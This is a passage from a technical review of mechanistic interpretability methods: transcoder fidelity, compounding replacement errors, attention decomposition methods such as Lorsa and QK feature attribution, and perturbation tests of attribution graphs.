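Suppose a layer's MLP would receive $\mathbf{x}$ in the original model, but the transcoder $T$ that replaces it receives $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$, where $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is the distortion from earlier layers. The layer's total error is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - T(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}) = \left[\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - T(\mathbf{x})\right] + \left[T(\mathbf{x}) - T(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta})\right].$$

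FVU measures only $\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - T(\mathbf{x})$, the ordinary reconstruction error. The remaining part is the transcoder's reaction to the distortion. Training does little to constrain this reaction when $\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta}$ is unlike anything the original model produces.

How much damage builds up depends on the directions of the errors and on what later layers do to them. Suppose that each of 17 transcoders adds a new error of length 1, and that each layer changes the length of the distortion it receives by a fixed percentage. The final distortion has these lengths:

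| Effect of each layer on existing distortion | All errors in the same direction | Errors at right angles to each other |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinks it by 10% | 8.3 | 2.3 |
| Leaves it unchanged | 17 | 4.1 |
| Increases it by 10% | 40.5 | 10.8 |

Errors can also cancel. If each layer's error exactly reversed the previous layer's, and layers passed on existing distortion unchanged, the total distortion would never exceed 1. All these cases have the same reconstruction error at each layer, but the final distortion ranges from 1 to 40.

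In real models, early errors fade as the residual stream grows, just as other early information does, but thresholds can magnify errors. For example, if a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 1 and an input of 1.05, a distortion of −0.1 lowers the input to 0.95 and the feature outputs zero. Its activation has changed by 1.05, about ten times the distortion.

### Top-1 agreement on 18L

Ameisen and colleagues ran the full replacement test on 18L. They used short passages from an open collection of text and kept only tokens that 18L predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. With their largest CLT, the replacement model and the original agreed on the most likely next token for 50% of the test prompts. Agreement rose with dictionary size and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs.

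Since 18L was right about all of these tokens, the replacement model was wrong about half of them. It did much better than guessing from a vocabulary of thousands of tokens, but it is far too inaccurate to substitute for 18L.

A small loss at each layer is enough to produce this result. If each of the 17 replaced MLPs independently spoiled the top prediction on 4% of tokens, half of the predictions would survive:

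$$0.96^{17} \approx 0.50.$$

This calculation is only an illustration, because real errors aren't independent and a later one can restore the right token. But it shows that fidelity per layer has to improve as models get deeper just to keep top-1 agreement constant. In a 36-layer model, the same 4% loss per layer would leave only 23% of predictions intact. To reach 90% agreement, 18L could lose only about 0.6% of predictions per layer, and the 36-layer model about 0.3%.

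The result is also for 18L, whose CLT has about half the reconstruction error of the largest one for Haiku, so a full replacement of Haiku would probably match the original model's output less often.

Training on the final output is one way to limit compounding errors, but on GPT-2 it lowered the KL divergence without improving the graphs' replacement score.

### The 98.7% result on Qwen3

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a much higher figure. It traces circuits in Qwen3 models that manage a chat assistant's memory. The assistant calls the model separately to extract facts from a conversation (Write), decide whether each fact should change what it has stored (Manage), and answer questions from the stored facts (Read). The researchers used existing PLTs and checked each replacement model against the original on 50 prompts for each operation.

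| Qwen3 model | Top-1 agreement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| 4B | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| 8B | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| 14B | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

With 150 prompts per model, these percentages correspond to two or four disagreements. If they came from full replacement models, fidelity would have improved greatly since the 18L test. But in describing the check, Mao and colleagues don't specify whether they added reconstruction errors back or froze attention. The local replacement model they use for their attribution graphs does both, and several features of the results suggest the check used it too.

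The highest KL value is less than a hundredth of the 0.33 that Lindsey and colleagues measured for a full replacement of GPT-2, a much smaller model than most of these.

Rounding could explain values this small. With errors added back and attention frozen, a replacement model should match the original exactly, apart from numerical imprecision. Mao and colleagues ran their experiments in bfloat16, a number format with two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.125 apart. If the models' output scores lie in that range, rounding alone could produce a KL divergence of around 0.001 and occasionally reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens.

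Agreement also doesn't fall with model size: it is the same for the largest model, 14B, as for the smallest, 0.6B. One would expect the largest to do worst in a full replacement, because every model has 163,840 features per layer while the residual stream grows from 1,024 dimensions at 0.6B to 5,120 at 14B, and the number of layers from 28 to 40.

None of this is conclusive, because easy prompts could also raise agreement. Each prompt ends partway through a structured answer, which limits the likely next tokens. For Manage, the model has to choose one of four words listed in the instructions. For Read, the answer is often in the memory included in the prompt. Mao and colleagues limited their circuit analysis to cases that the model handled correctly. If the 50 prompts came from the same pool, they were easier still. The 18L test, by contrast, excluded every token that the model predicted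 with high confidence.

The 98.7% figure is therefore not comparable with the 50% figure, and it isn't good evidence of progress. Mao and colleagues also use the high agreement to rule out poor transcoders as the reason they found no detectable Write or Read circuit at 0.6B. If they added the errors back, the check can't rule out poor transcoders, because even a transcoder that always output zero would pass, and the missing circuits could be in the error terms.

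### Full replacement in vision transformers

Image models offer a clearer test. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token, then adds a token called CLS, whose final state determines the label. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* tests replacing more and more of the MLPs in CLIP, a model that matches images with text labels, with transcoders. The researchers trained the transcoders only on the original model's activations and let errors pass from layer to layer.

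The table below shows the percentage of images that the 12-layer CLIP ViT-B/32 labels correctly in two 100-category datasets. The transcoders replace the MLPs for all tokens.

| Layers replaced | CIFAR-100, CLT | CIFAR-100, PLTs | ImageNet-100, CLT | ImageNet-100, PLTs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 61.65 | 80.42 | 80.42 |
| Last 2 | 61.20 | 61.48 | 80.58 | 80.74 |
| Last 5 | 62.08 | 61.10 | 80.44 | 80.02 |
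| Last 9 | 54.84 | 56.16 | 75.36 | 76.54 |
| All 12 | 51.12 | 53.89 | 68.90 | 70.10 |

Accuracy barely changes until the replacement extends into the first half of the model, because errors made earlier have more layers left in which to compound. The later transcoders aren't more accurate: on CIFAR-100, the CLT's reconstruction is worst around layers 7 to 9, counting from 0, where it leaves about 14% of the variance unexplained. But replacing layers 7 to 11 doesn't lower accuracy, while replacing layers 3 to 6 as well lowers it by 7 points.

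Late errors also have little opportunity to affect the label. Patches influence the CLS token only through attention, so an error that the last MLP makes on a patch can't reach the token. In a language model, every position makes its own prediction, so success with late layers in CLIP may not carry over. The same caution applies to the study's test of replacing all 12 MLPs for the CLS token alone. Accuracy was 61.74% on CIFAR-100 and 80.86% on ImageNet-100, but the patches still went through the original MLPs and kept supplying the CLS token with nearly undistorted information.

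PLTs did slightly better than the CLT when they replaced every MLP, the reverse of the result on 18L. This may be because a CLT feature that fires wrongly in an early layer adds its error directly to the reconstruction at every later layer. The study doesn't test this explanation, and the differences are only 1 to 3 points.

Full replacement can do much less damage than the table suggests. A JumpReLU CLT for ViT-B/16, a version of CLIP with smaller patches, reduced ImageNet-100 accuracy only from 84.34% to 83.12%. Its average FVU was 5%, less than half that of the largest Haiku CLT if the two error measures are comparable.

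Average error doesn't reliably predict accuracy loss, though. On CIFAR-100, JumpReLU and TopK CLTs for ViT-B/16 both had an FVU of about 6.3%, but the JumpReLU version lost 3.5 points of accuracy and the TopK version lost 7.2. The difference must come from where the errors fall or how the transcoders react to distorted inputs, neither of which FVU measures.

These tests are also more lenient than the one on 18L. Each model chooses among 100 categories, and the two can have the same labelling accuracy without agreeing on any particular image. The researchers trained and tested each CLT on images from the same collection. The TopK versions had 128 active features in every layer, compared with about five in the largest CLT for 18L, so their attribution graphs would be far more crowded.

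### Replacing part of an image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (*DifFRACT*, 2026) applied transcoders to FLUX.1 schnell, a model that generates images from text. The model starts from noise and runs the same network four times, removing some of the noise each time. Its first 19 blocks have separate MLPs for image and text, and the researchers trained 32 transcoders to cover both MLPs in the first 16 of these blocks. Training transcoders for the other 38 blocks, which process image and text together, would have exceeded their compute budget. Counting one MLP for each of those 38 blocks, the transcoders cover 42% of the model's 76 MLPs.

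Mazur and colleagues' training results illustrate how sensitive transcoders are to changes in their input. The activations an MLP receives differ between denoising steps, so the researchers give each transcoder the current step as an extra input. Without this information, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features. These results used only activations from the original model, and transcoders could do worse on distorted ones. In an uncorrected replacement, distortion would also build up across blocks and carry over from one denoising step to the next.

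The attribution graphs avoid the problem by adding back the errors of all 32 transcoders, separately for each prompt and step. For features in the image stream, other features supply 46% of the total attribution in a pruned graph and error nodes supply 30%. Some of that 30% comes from branches that the researchers did not explore, to save compute, so the figure overstates the transcoders' own error. For features in the text stream, other features supply 84%.

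In the study's steering experiments, a transcoder computes only the MLP that contains the altered feature, and the rest of the model runs unchanged. Suppressing cat features on prompts that asked for a cat, for example, removed the cat from 88.9% of the images. These results are good evidence that individual features affect the image, but they don't establish that the transcoders could generate an image if they replaced every MLP at once.

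### Weights that hold across prompts

Even a replacement model that matched every output wouldn't be readable as a whole, because each attribution graph covers a single prompt and there are too many possible prompts to examine one by one. Researchers need connections between features that hold on every prompt, like the weights in an ordinary network. Ameisen and colleagues describe a globally valid circuit as the ultimate aim of circuit research and acknowledge that their graphs are valid only locally.

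Transcoders do provide a candidate. The virtual weight from a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to a target feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

$$V_{s \to t} = \left(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} \mathbf{w}_{dec}^{s \to \ell}\right) \cdot \mathbf{w}_{enc}^{t},$$

where $\mathbf{w}_{dec}^{s \to \ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{w}_{enc}^{t}$ is the target's encoder vector. As with PLTs, this weight is fixed, and only the source's activation depends on the prompt.

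Nearly every pair of features has a nonzero virtual weight, even pairs that are never active together. Weights between those pairs have no effect on what the model does, and Ameisen and colleagues call them interference. They arise because millions of features share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so their vectors can't all be at right angles. In 4,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, and the largest dot product among that many random pairs would be about 0.12. A weight nearly eight times the typical size could therefore arise by chance.

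To measure interference in 18L, the researchers took 1,000 features that are active on addition problems and computed all their virtual weights to and from other features. They checked which connected pairs were ever active together in about 150 million tokens of text. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. The researchers call this suggestive but not conclusive, because the sample may have missed rare tokens on which those connections matter. They interpret strong negative weights differently, because a feature that strongly inhibits another may be why the two are never active together.

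One way to filter out interference is to weight each connection by how active the source is when the target is active. Ameisen and colleagues use

$$V_{s \to t}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of source and target, and TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. They tried it on a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights led to features with no clear connection to games. Ranking by TWERA removed many of these and kept sensible ones, such as a feature for the sport Ultimate frisbee.

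The correction also has drawbacks. A virtual weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, as intended. But a weight of 0.01 becomes 2 if the source's weighted average activation is 200, so the ranking can depend more on which features occur together than on how strongly they connect. TWERA also misses inhibition, because if one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together and their connection gets a score of zero. And since TWERA is an average over a sample of text, it gives almost no weight to connections that matter only on rare prompts, which are the ones that would most interest an auditor looking for a hidden mechanism.

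### What worked for addition

Restricting the analysis to a narrow task worked better. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 problems $a + b$ with $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 99, and kept only features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining virtual weights made sense. Features that detect one of the numbers feed lookup-table features, which respond to combinations such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup-table features then feed features that represent properties of the sum, such as ending in 5.

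The intermediate stage has a mathematical explanation. Before its threshold, a feature that reads the two numbers directly receives a contribution $u(a)$ from one number and $v(b)$ from the other. Its total input $p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b)$ must therefore satisfy

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4).$$

If the feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both terms on the left exceed the threshold, so at least one term on the right must exceed it too. The feature then also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which sum to 4 and 6. No feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" in a single step, so the replacement model needs an intermediate step, something like a lookup table.

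Interventions in Haiku partly confirmed this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95 for 36 + 59, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but Haiku answered 91.

Addition is an unusually favourable case because the researchers could plot each feature's response to every possible problem. They still mislabelled some features when they worked from examples in ordinary text. For instance, they took a lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 to be a feature for sums ending in 5. Most subjects have no complete list of inputs that researchers could use to catch such mistakes.

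Outside addition, Ameisen and colleagues found most global connections difficult to understand, with exceptions such as those from features for specific kinds of harm to general features for harmful requests. Part of the difficulty is that virtual weights describe only direct connections at a single token, so they leave out the influence that one token's features have on another's through attention.

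## Attention, the part that is not replaced

Fidelity scores for cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) measure how well they imitate a model's MLPs, not its attention. The full replacement model reaches 50% top-1 agreement on 18L while keeping all the original attention layers. The local replacement model freezes the attention patterns. A perfect CLT would give 100% top-1 agreement and a replacement score of 1 for every graph, but the graphs still wouldn't explain why information moved from one token to another.

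### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel, each with its own attention pattern. Two separate sets of weights govern a head. The query-key (QK) weights determine where it looks, and the output-value (OV) weights determine what it copies from there. For a token at position $q$ and an earlier one at position $k$, the head computes a score

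$$s_{qk} = \mathbf{x}_q^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{x}_k,$$

where $\mathbf{x}_q$ and $\mathbf{x}_k$ are the residual streams at the two positions. Leaving out a scaling constant, it turns the scores into weights that sum to 1 and adds up what it reads:

$$\alpha_{qk} = \frac{e^{s_{qk}}}{\sum_{k'} e^{s_{qk'}}}, \qquad \mathrm{output}_q = \sum_{k} \alpha_{qk}\,W_{OV}\,\mathbf{x}_k.$$

Because Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights $\alpha_{qk}$, their graphs capture the OV side of attention but omit the QK side. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but "National" has hardly any influence on the answer in the graph. The researchers suspect that it matters mainly by changing where heads attend, which the graph can't show.

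### Two graphs that miss the answer

For some prompts, explaining the output means explaining why the attention heads attend to a particular token. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally" by induction, which is copying a pattern from earlier in the text. The graph from Ameisen and colleagues has a strong direct edge from "Sally" features on the first "Sally" to the output "Sally". It shows that Haiku answered "Sally" because it attended to the earlier "Sally", but not why it attended there.

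The other failure occurs on a multiple-choice question. Haiku is asked when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and answers "B". The graph shows features for the letter B, active at the option's label, feeding the output "B". It omits the step that selected B over A and C, which is the only part of the computation that depends on when the war ended.

Neither failure necessarily lowers a graph's scores, because a path through frozen attention counts as explained. Zhuo and colleagues' prompt filter would exclude both prompts, since "Sally" and "B" already appear in them, so their average scores don't reflect this kind of failure.

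### Attributing attention to pairs of features

Anthropic's own repair came four months after the original method. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, acknowledge that for many prompts the missing QK information makes attribution graphs useless. Their method starts by using SAEs to write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, a constant and an error:

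$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{e}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is its decoder vector. Substituting this for both positions in the attention score gives one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{qk} = \sum_{i,j} a_i^{q}\,a_j^{k}\;\mathbf{v}_i^\top W_{QK}\,\mathbf{v}_j \;+\; \text{terms containing } \mathbf{b} \text{ or } \mathbf{e}.$$

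Researchers can then rank the pairs by size and read off what the head was matching.

The terms always add up to the true score, however poor the SAEs are, just as the local replacement model always matches the original's output. The share of the score that comes from feature pairs would be a useful measure of fidelity. Errors on either the query or key side reduce it. If the features reconstruct each residual stream in the right direction but at only 80% of its length, feature pairs supply $0.8 \times 0.8$, or 64%, of the score, ignoring the constant. Kamath and colleagues give no overall figure for this share.

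The method also has to identify which heads carried each edge. This is very hard in transcoder graphs because an edge can pass through one head, or none, at every layer between two features. In a model with 12 heads per layer, two features ten attention layers apart have $13^{10}$ possible routes between them, or about 138 billion. The method avoids this by placing SAE features at every layer, so that no edge spans more than one attention layer. It can then split each edge into "head loadings", the amounts that individual heads contribute.

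Kamath and colleagues also tried two designs that keep transcoder-like parts. One adds SAEs on the output of each attention layer. The other uses multi-token transcoders, whose features each read at one token and write at another through a weighted mix of the original heads' attention patterns. A post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of interpretability papers, describes them in more detail. In both designs, reconstruction errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions. The SAE graphs they used instead to explain attention avoid this accumulation, but lose the main advantage of transcoders, because their edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

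The results on individual prompts are good. At the second "Aunt", the heads that fetch "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching first names with a title just before them. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the fetching heads' input at "Sally", Haiku predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze attention in all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many heads was enough, which suggests that later heads normally compensate. A graph with frozen attention can't show this compensation.

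On the multiple-choice question, the important heads tend to attend to correct answers, and more strongly when the prompt calls for a choice. Haiku's answer changed when the researchers weakened the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to another option. We still don't know how Haiku determines which option is correct, because error nodes hide the relevant inputs.

Another example shows how much information a graph can lose by summing over heads. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, features on the word "banana" feed the features behind the answer, but differences in those inputs don't explain the different answers. The answers differ because one set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits and another set does when it doesn't. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads'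 queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had expected Haiku to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

QK attributions explain individual attention scores, but the attention pattern depends on how those scores compare. If two tokens have scores of 5 and 3, the first gets 88% of the attention. If the second token's score rises to 7, the first gets only 12%, even though the attributions for its own score haven't changed. Researchers have to inspect the other positions by hand to find such competition.

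Some methods explain attention without imitating any part of the model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space in which queries and keys meet into a few readable components. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* presents ACC++, which uses a single run of the model to find the signals that cause a head to attend to a token. Progress on these methods would help people understand attention, but it wouldn't make replacement models more faithful.

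### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, do build a replacement for attention. They hypothesize attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and several heads can share one job. As evidence, they cite heads that both continue sequences such as Monday to Tuesday and form acronyms, and a study in which attempts to interpret GPT-2's heads failed for more than 90% of them.

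Their replacement, Low-Rank Sparse Attention or Lorsa, has thousands of small heads per layer. Each one reads a single direction, $\mathbf{w}_v$, and writes a single direction, $\mathbf{w}_o$. Its activation at position $q$ is

$$z_q = \sum_{k \le q} \alpha_{qk}\,(\mathbf{w}_v \cdot \mathbf{x}_k),$$

and it adds $z_q\,\mathbf{w}_o$ to the output. Only the heads with the largest activations stay on. Lorsa learns to predict the attention layer's output from its input, so it is to attention roughly what a transcoder is to an MLP.

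| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 33,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of QK weights in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa heads are often interpretable. On the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama carry the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and the third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. About a quarter of the units that Lorsa learned were spread over several original heads, which supports the superposition hypothesis.

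Lorsa simplifies what attention heads copy much more than where they attend. He and colleagues would have preferred one-dimensional QK weights too, but performance dropped significantly as they reduced the dimension, especially below its original size. They therefore kept the original size and had groups of 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share QK weights. Explaining why a Lorsa head attends to a token still requires a further decomposition into feature pairs.

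In automated tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as SAE features, with 6 wins, 3 losses and 15 ties. To measure fidelity, which these tests don't, the researchers fitted a scaling law that relates Lorsa's error to the number of heads and the number active, and compared it with one for SAEs. The law describes how well Lorsa imitates attention layers, but not how errors compound when Lorsa replaces all of them.

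Training has also improved. Attention outputs occupy relatively few dimensions, which is the main reason dictionaries trained on them end up with many dead features, according to *Llamascopium*, the software page of OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) describes how to initialize each Lorsa head inside the subspace that an original head uses. It suggests that the same idea might help transcoders and CLTs, but leaves that for later work.

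### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, OpenMOSS introduced complete replacement models, which combine Lorsa for attention with transcoders for MLPs. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia users could build graphs with them for Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs have separate nodes for Lorsa heads, and each node lists the features and feature pairs that most affect where the head attends. The "Sally" graph was uninformative because it lacked this information. Neither the announcement nor Neuronpedia's release page, *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, gives reconstruction error, output agreement or graph scores.

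Full replacement is harder for these models because about twice as many parts can go wrong. If replacements for 18L's 17 MLPs and 18 attention layers each independently changed 4% of top predictions, only $0.96^{35}$, or 24%, would remain unchanged, compared with about half if only the MLPs were replaced. The accumulation of errors that Kamath and colleagues saw suggests that the problem is serious.

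Graph scores could also fall when researchers add attention nodes, even if the MLP transcoders stay the same. Suppose a graph with frozen attention has a replacement score of 0.60, and each path now also passes through two Lorsa nodes that each get 10% of their input from error. The score becomes $0.60 \times 0.9^2$, or about 0.49. The lower score would be more accurate, because the original score included no error from the attention steps.

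### Making the model's own attention sparse

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, take the opposite approach and change the language model until its attention is simple enough to trace. For every pair of tokens, each head draws a 0 or a 1, with a probability that depends on how well the query and key match. A 0 blocks the connection. Further training then minimises the expected number of open connections while keeping the model's prediction loss below a target $\tau$:

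$$\min_\theta \sum_{\ell} \mathbb{E}\left[|A_\ell|\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le \tau.$$

$A_\ell$ is the table of zeros and ones at layer $\ell$, CE is the cross-entropy loss and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.

The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters and an original loss of 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. GPT-2 kept only 0.22% of its attention connections, and OLMo kept 0.44%. For GPT-2, that is fewer than ten connections per head in a 64-token passage.

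Draye and colleagues tested how this affects circuit tracing by training one CLT on the original GPT-2 and another on the sparse version, then comparing ten pruned attribution graphs. The sparse model needed 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to account for 90% of the attribution along an edge. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80% of the effect of the "large" features on the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. Computing the attributions for a graph took minutes instead of hours.

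These figures measure simplicity in the sparse model, not the original. The sparse GPT-2 predicts text almost as well as the original, but it may compute its answers differently, since the method works by getting the model to reorganise its attention. A simple circuit in the sparse model is therefore only a hypothesis about the original. This objection doesn't apply if a developer deploys the sparse model itself, because the circuits then belong to the model in use. Draye and colleagues tested CLTs only on GPT-2 because training them for OLMo would have cost too much. They report replacement scores above 80% for both versions of GPT-2, which doesn't indicate that sparser attention made the MLPs easier to imitate.

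The antonym example also shows why a circuit may not carry over from one model to another. Draye and colleagues consider their result consistent with Kamath and colleagues' finding for a similar French prompt in Haiku. But in Haiku, "opposite" features acted on the query side, at the end of the prompt, while in the sparse GPT-2 they acted mainly on the key side, at the word "large". The two models may solve the task differently, or the extra training may have moved the information. Running the same analysis on the original GPT-2 could help distinguish these explanations, but its circuit is much more complicated.

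### Whether attention has a fidelity trend

There is no established trend in the fidelity of attention replacements. The Lorsa scaling law comes closest because it varies the number of heads while keeping the design fixed, but a trend in whole-model fidelity would require results from models with all their attention layers replaced. The other evidence consists of smaller circuits in a modified GPT-2 and successful interventions on a few Haiku prompts, and neither can be measured on the same scale as a CLT's error.

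Better CLTs don't explain attention either. Zhuo and colleagues still replace only the MLPs in their 2026 comparison, so their gain of 0.04 in replacement score leaves attention as unexplained as it was in March 2025. Any forecast that extends the scaling law for CLTs likewise predicts the error only in the MLPs, not in attention. Repeating the top-1 test on the same tokens, first with only the MLPs replaced and then with attention replaced as well, would give a first measurement of how much attention adds to the mismatch.

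## Perturbation tests and toy models

Circuit tracing relies on the assumption that a replacement model's mechanisms get closer to the original's as its error falls. Training doesn't guarantee this, because it compares the two models only on activations that the training text produces. Suppose an MLP writes a certain vector whenever a signal $u$ is present in the residual stream, and that $u$ and a second signal $v$ always appear together in the training text, at the same strength. A transcoder that writes the same vector in response to $v$ and ignores $u$ would have zero error. The difference would show only if someone raised $u$ without raising $v$, which would change the MLP's output but not the transcoder's. Researchers look for such differences by changing activations artificially.

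Olah (2025) points out in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that training does limit how far a replacement model's mechanisms can differ from the original model's. Different sorting algorithms can produce the same sorted list, but two algorithms that also had the same memory contents after every operation would probably be the same algorithm. Transcoders are under a similar constraint because they have to match the original model after every MLP. The constraint is weaker for a CLT, whose reconstruction at layer 10 can come from features that read at layer 1, bypassing whatever the layers in between computed.

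### What a perturbation can test

Ameisen and colleagues use constrained patching for most of their interventions. They change a feature's activation, calculate how this alters each MLP output up to a chosen layer, and hold those outputs at the altered values while the rest of the original model runs. Attention patterns stay frozen. Adding the feature's decoder vectors at every layer instead could count its effect twice, because a change at layer 2 may already cause the change at layer 3.

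Under this procedure, a direct edge in an attribution graph is almost certain to pass the test. Suppose feature A has an activation of 4, and the dot product of its decoder vector with feature B's encoder vector is 0.5. The graph then shows A contributing 2 to B's input. Setting A to zero removes four times its decoder vector from the residual stream, which lowers B's input by 2. This follows from the transcoder's weights and would happen even if nothing in the original model corresponded to B. The result is guaranteed when the patched range extends to B's layer. With a shorter range, the MLPs in between can change it.

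Multi-step effects are a real test of the graph because the transcoder's weights don't guarantee them. If the graph shows feature A exciting B and B exciting C, suppressing A should lower C partly through B. That happens only if the original model's MLPs write less of what B's decoder writes when they read the altered residual stream.

Perturbation tests can also check parallel routes. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one route to "basketball" from features for Jordan and another from features for the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues found that suppressing either group of features had a large effect on the answer but a comparatively small effect on the other group, as the graph predicts.

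### How well graphs predict the effects

Ameisen and colleagues also tested graphs more systematically on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature (set it to zero) and measured the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after. A feature's total influence on the output, counting all paths through the graph, predicted the size of this effect better than its direct edge to the output. Both were better predictors than the feature's activation alone.

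They then compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with how much ablating the first changed the second. The average Spearman correlation, which equals 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.72, so the graphs were fairly good at identifying which features would change most.

The figure is weaker evidence about mechanism than it might seem. It compares rankings, which can be right even when the predicted sizes are wrong. Because influence scores have no sign, the researchers also used absolute changes, so a feature that rose when it should have fallen could still count as a success. The correlation also pools multi-step effects with direct ones, many of which were nearly certain to match. A correlation for multi-step effects alone would be more informative and probably lower.

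The interventions in individual case studies are coarser still. Ameisen and colleagues usually perturb a group of related features, choose the range of layers that gives the largest effect, and check whether other groups change in the expected direction. Setting features to zero often has too little effect, so they set them to negative multiples of their original values. In the acronym example that ends in "DAG", reversing the sign of a feature for "say a word with A in second place" had only a minor effect on the answer, and a clear effect required minus five times its activation. They suspect that such interventions capture only part of a mechanism even when the graph describes it correctly. But the effects would also be weak if the original model relied on a feature less than the graph implied.

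Redundancy also makes perturbation tests harder to interpret. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which compares ways of extracting small circuits from CLTs, reports that ablating most features one at a time had no effect. On average, only about 185 features had any effect in Gemma-2-2B and about 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. If several features carry the same information, removing one may change nothing even though the group matters, so a null result for a single feature is weak evidence that the graph is wrong.

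### Comparing the responses of both models

A more demanding experiment is to make the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, then compare the downstream effects. Ameisen and colleagues did this on 18L with attention frozen in both models, perturbing one token position at a time. They measured each model's response at every later layer by subtracting the unperturbed activations from the perturbed ones.

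One layer after the intervention, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Cosine similarity compares direction only, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. If the squared error is divided by the squared length of the original's response, the two measures are related by

$$\text{error} = 1 - 2\rho\cos\theta + \rho^2,$$

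where $\theta$ is the angle between the responses and $\rho$ is the length of the replacement's response divided by the length of the original's. With a cosine of 0.8, the lowest possible error is 0.36, and responses of equal length give 0.40. Since the reported figures are averages, the formula applies only roughly, but it suggests that the replacement's response had about the right size after one layer and that most of the error came from an angle of around 37 degrees.

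The discrepancies then compound over later layers. The predicted direction of the response gradually becomes less accurate, and Ameisen and colleagues say the effect on its size can be catastrophic. For example, a predicted response that is three times too long and has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the true response has an error of 7, whereas predicting no response would give an error of 1.

They suspect that frozen normalisation causes the errors in size. In the original model, a large perturbation lengthens the residual stream vector, and normalisation then divides everything by a larger number, which dampens the effect. The local replacement model keeps dividing by the number from before the perturbation. If its response grew by an extra 20% at every layer, it would be about six times too large after ten layers. This problem could be fixed without a better dictionary, but frozen normalisation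 doesn't explain the errors in direction.

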